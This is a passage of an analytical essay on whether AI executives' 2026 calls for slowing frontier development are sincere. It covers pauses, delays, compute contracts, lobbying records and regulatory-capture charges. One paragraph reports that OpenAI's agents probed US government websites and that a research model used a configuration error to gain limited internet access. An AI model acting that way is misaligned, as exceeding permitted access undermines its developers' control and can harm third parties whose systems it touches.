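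Altman's own statements conflict with the claim that competition left OpenAI no choice. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He can still cite competition to explain why OpenAI moves quickly, but he can't use it to excuse recklessness.

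The Trump administration opposed a slowdown. A few days before the essay appeared, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued that the whole country was unable to pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." There is little public evidence that China's government is racing to superintelligence. The day after the essay, Donald Trump dismissed the dangers instead of claiming that the US had no choice. He told reporters that the US led China and that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Trump later said that America was ahead "by a lot" and would not be putting on the brakes, though a longer lead makes it easier for a country to slow down.

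David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they refused, their appeal would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors.

The dare is too strict a test of sincerity, because an AI company, like the potters, could sincerely want a rule for everyone and still have good reason not to go first. But the dare is fair when a company can act alone without giving up much, and Amodei had said this was true of his first step.

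### What the companies then did

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a far smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also pointed out that such checks remain "company-controlled" until companies make firm public commitments. But evaluators can make later promises believable, because if Anthropic says it has stopped a training run, someone from outside will be there to check.

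OpenAI paused training again that month. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites, and hours later it said it had stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says instead that OpenAI paused because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

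The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It would therefore have started around 20 September, several days before OpenAI announced it. Both outlets reported the resumption only on 24 October, so for about three weeks a competitor who relied on the news might have thought that OpenAI was still pausing. Outside evaluators could have corrected that mistake if they had been free to report what they saw.

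These pauses responded to things that had already gone wrong, but in November Anthropic slowed down without an accident to prompt it. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to spend more time on its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

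Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese rival.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much the two measures slow down AI itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model suggests the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working while the training run waited and could improve their methods, so the run should produce a better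 model than it would have in November. Customers may therefore wait six weeks longer for a new product even though the technology is hardly behind schedule.

Lifland expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. He estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

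A 14-day wait before researchers can use each new model could add up to a delay of four weeks, as an example with invented figures shows. If each new model doubles the speed of research, then researchers who use the old model during the wait take 14 days to do what would have taken 7 with the new one. They lose 7 days with each generation of models, so after four generations they are 28 days behind.

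The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that the wait stays in force. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor may reach both milestones on the old schedule.

### Slack, or how little one company can do?

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that it had at least six weeks of slack, or that its managers believed it did. Like Robert Gardner, who cut the working day in his Preston mills before any law required it, they tried something that others in their industry had called too dangerous to do alone. OpenAI's pauses are also evidence of slack, because it stopped some of its training twice in three months and was still one of the leading AI companies in December.

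The comparison with Gardner has limits. He had a year of results to look back on, but Anthropic's delay will not end before January, so nobody yet knows what the company lost by waiting. Anthropic was also not the only company to lose time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had lost about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. Another asked whether the delay was real, since a company that has just finished one round of pretraining might spend the next weeks refining the result anyway. Amodei's statement does not rule this out, though the embedded evaluators may be able to.

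If the delay was real and slowed dangerous AI by only three days, that would give an executive weak grounds for arguing that it is useless for one company to hold back. The estimate covers only the effect of postponing one kind of work while the rest continued, and a company that also stopped its research would presumably cause a longer delay. It also leaves out the effect on competitors. Within hours of hearing about Anthropic's embedded evaluators, Altman promised to copy them. A leading company that acts alone may therefore achieve more than the direct effect suggests, and Anthropic's founders counted on this when they set out to lead by example.

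Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits will be great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. "Infeasible" suggests that companies have no choice, but all his reasons are about why a pause would be bad. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", which implies that Anthropic is able to stop. He must therefore mean that it is infeasible to get everyone else to stop too. Anthropic continues because he judges that to be better than leaving the field to others. Critics should treat this as a justification and ask whether the danger is as manageable as he thinks.

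Lifland expects that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

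Amodei's estimates partly support Lifland. In September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment. He also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and in November he put that lead at six to twelve months at most. So even if American companies used the whole lead, they would gain at most a year, the low end of what he hoped for, and any further time would have to come from an agreement with China. The November essay mentions such an agreement but is mainly about American law.

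Many people who build the models seem less confident than Amodei. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Charles Prince told investigators that a bank which stopped lending would have lost its bankers. An AI company now also risks losing people like Coxon if it does not slow down.

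### Pressure that the companies created themselves

Some of the pressure on AI companies comes from their own contracts. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, lists what Anthropic had recently agreed to pay for computing power: $35 billion to one supplier, $45 billion to another, more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. The newspaper treats these deals as proof that Amodei's call for a slowdown was insincere. The deals don't prove that, because Anthropic needs computers to serve its existing customers and do safety research, and it could use them for both while training new models more slowly.

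Obligations to suppliers make it harder to stop. Six weeks of Anthropic's SpaceX contract alone costs about $1.7 billion, whether or not the machines are in use. Anthropic is like Sartre's mill owner, who borrowed to buy machines and then had to sell three times as much cloth to pay for them. If its managers say in 2027 that these obligations prevent them from pausing, they may be right, but they took them on after years of warning that a pause might one day be necessary.

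Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before the second essay, so the company now also answers to public shareholders. OpenAI had also been preparing to go public, but Altman said in September that it would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision suggests that OpenAI had some control over at least this source of pressure.

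In an essay published early in 2026, Amodei described the money as a problem in its own right, calling the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Quartz singled out the remark because it came from the head of an AI company. A company that continues because it might earn trillions has a weaker excuse than one that would go bankrupt if it stopped, even if both feel unable to resist.

### What they asked lawmakers for

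AI companies can also be judged by whether they supported a law that would bind their rivals too, as the potters did and most cotton masters did not. In 2015, Altman promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was probably thinking of such promises when he wrote in September 2026 that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite.

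AI companies took different positions on regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for a federal law to override state AI rules. When the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation that May, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and other companies were urging the Senate to pass it. The ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

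California's SB 53 was another test that summer. The bill required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, having said after the Paris AI summit earlier that year that governments needed to enforce the transparency of such plans. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following European or federal arrangements instead. The governor signed the bill in September. In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, though Google complained that the rules might slow Europe down.

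The companies and the people around them also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a new political group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

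This record weakens any claim that competition forced Meta to act against its wishes, or that it forced Google to do so in the fight over state laws. OpenAI's record is mixed. It endorsed the employees' statement in July 2026 and welcomed a federal framework in September, but for much of the previous year it had worked to limit state rules that would have bound its rivals as well as itself.

Anthropic's record is the most consistent of the four, but not fully consistent. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Six weeks later, in his second essay, Amodei set out principles for legislation that were stricter than the company's draft on three points.

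| | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators, who would not need a licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| When the government may block a model | If it shows a court that a catastrophe is imminent | If the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public |
| State laws | The bill would override some of them | States could go further in most areas |

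Anthropic had said after the leak that its wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it, so the company may have listened to its critics. Or it may have asked for less in private than its chief executive was willing to ask for in public. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with Amodei that states must remain free to act and that a new law should not weaken companies' liability for harm. The next draft Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence than either document.

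A company also risks little by asking for a law that it expects to arrive too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right that they are so slow, a company cannot meet its obligations by asking for rules and continuing at full speed until they come. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by starting with a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

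### Who gains from a slowdown?

Like Sacks, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown for their own benefit. He told the Global Times that the leaders were trying to turn a short-term advantage into "lasting institutional barriers" for other firms. He also thought that talk of restraint suited Anthropic's plans to sell shares, because the company could present slower growth as responsibility. The newspaper repeated a claim that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work, although the company had announced a pause of several weeks at the start of that month.

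These accusers have interests too. Sacks has spent his career investing in technology companies, and the Chinese government would like the United States to lift the chip export controls that Amodei wants to keep. They also disagree about who would benefit from a slowdown. Sacks worried that it would let China catch up, while the analysts in the Global Times saw a plan to hold China back.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's second step, "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set limits for everyone, and the antitrust waiver would let them do it together. Gomez competes with those labs, but he is right that companies allowed to agree on the pace of development could also use that permission to keep out newcomers.

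The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory audits would cost a large company little relative to its income but might cost a small one a great deal, so they could protect the leaders unless the law exempted smaller developers. The waiting period would have the opposite effect, because it would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would mainly delay the few leading companies, and smaller competitors could use those 60 or 90 days to catch up.
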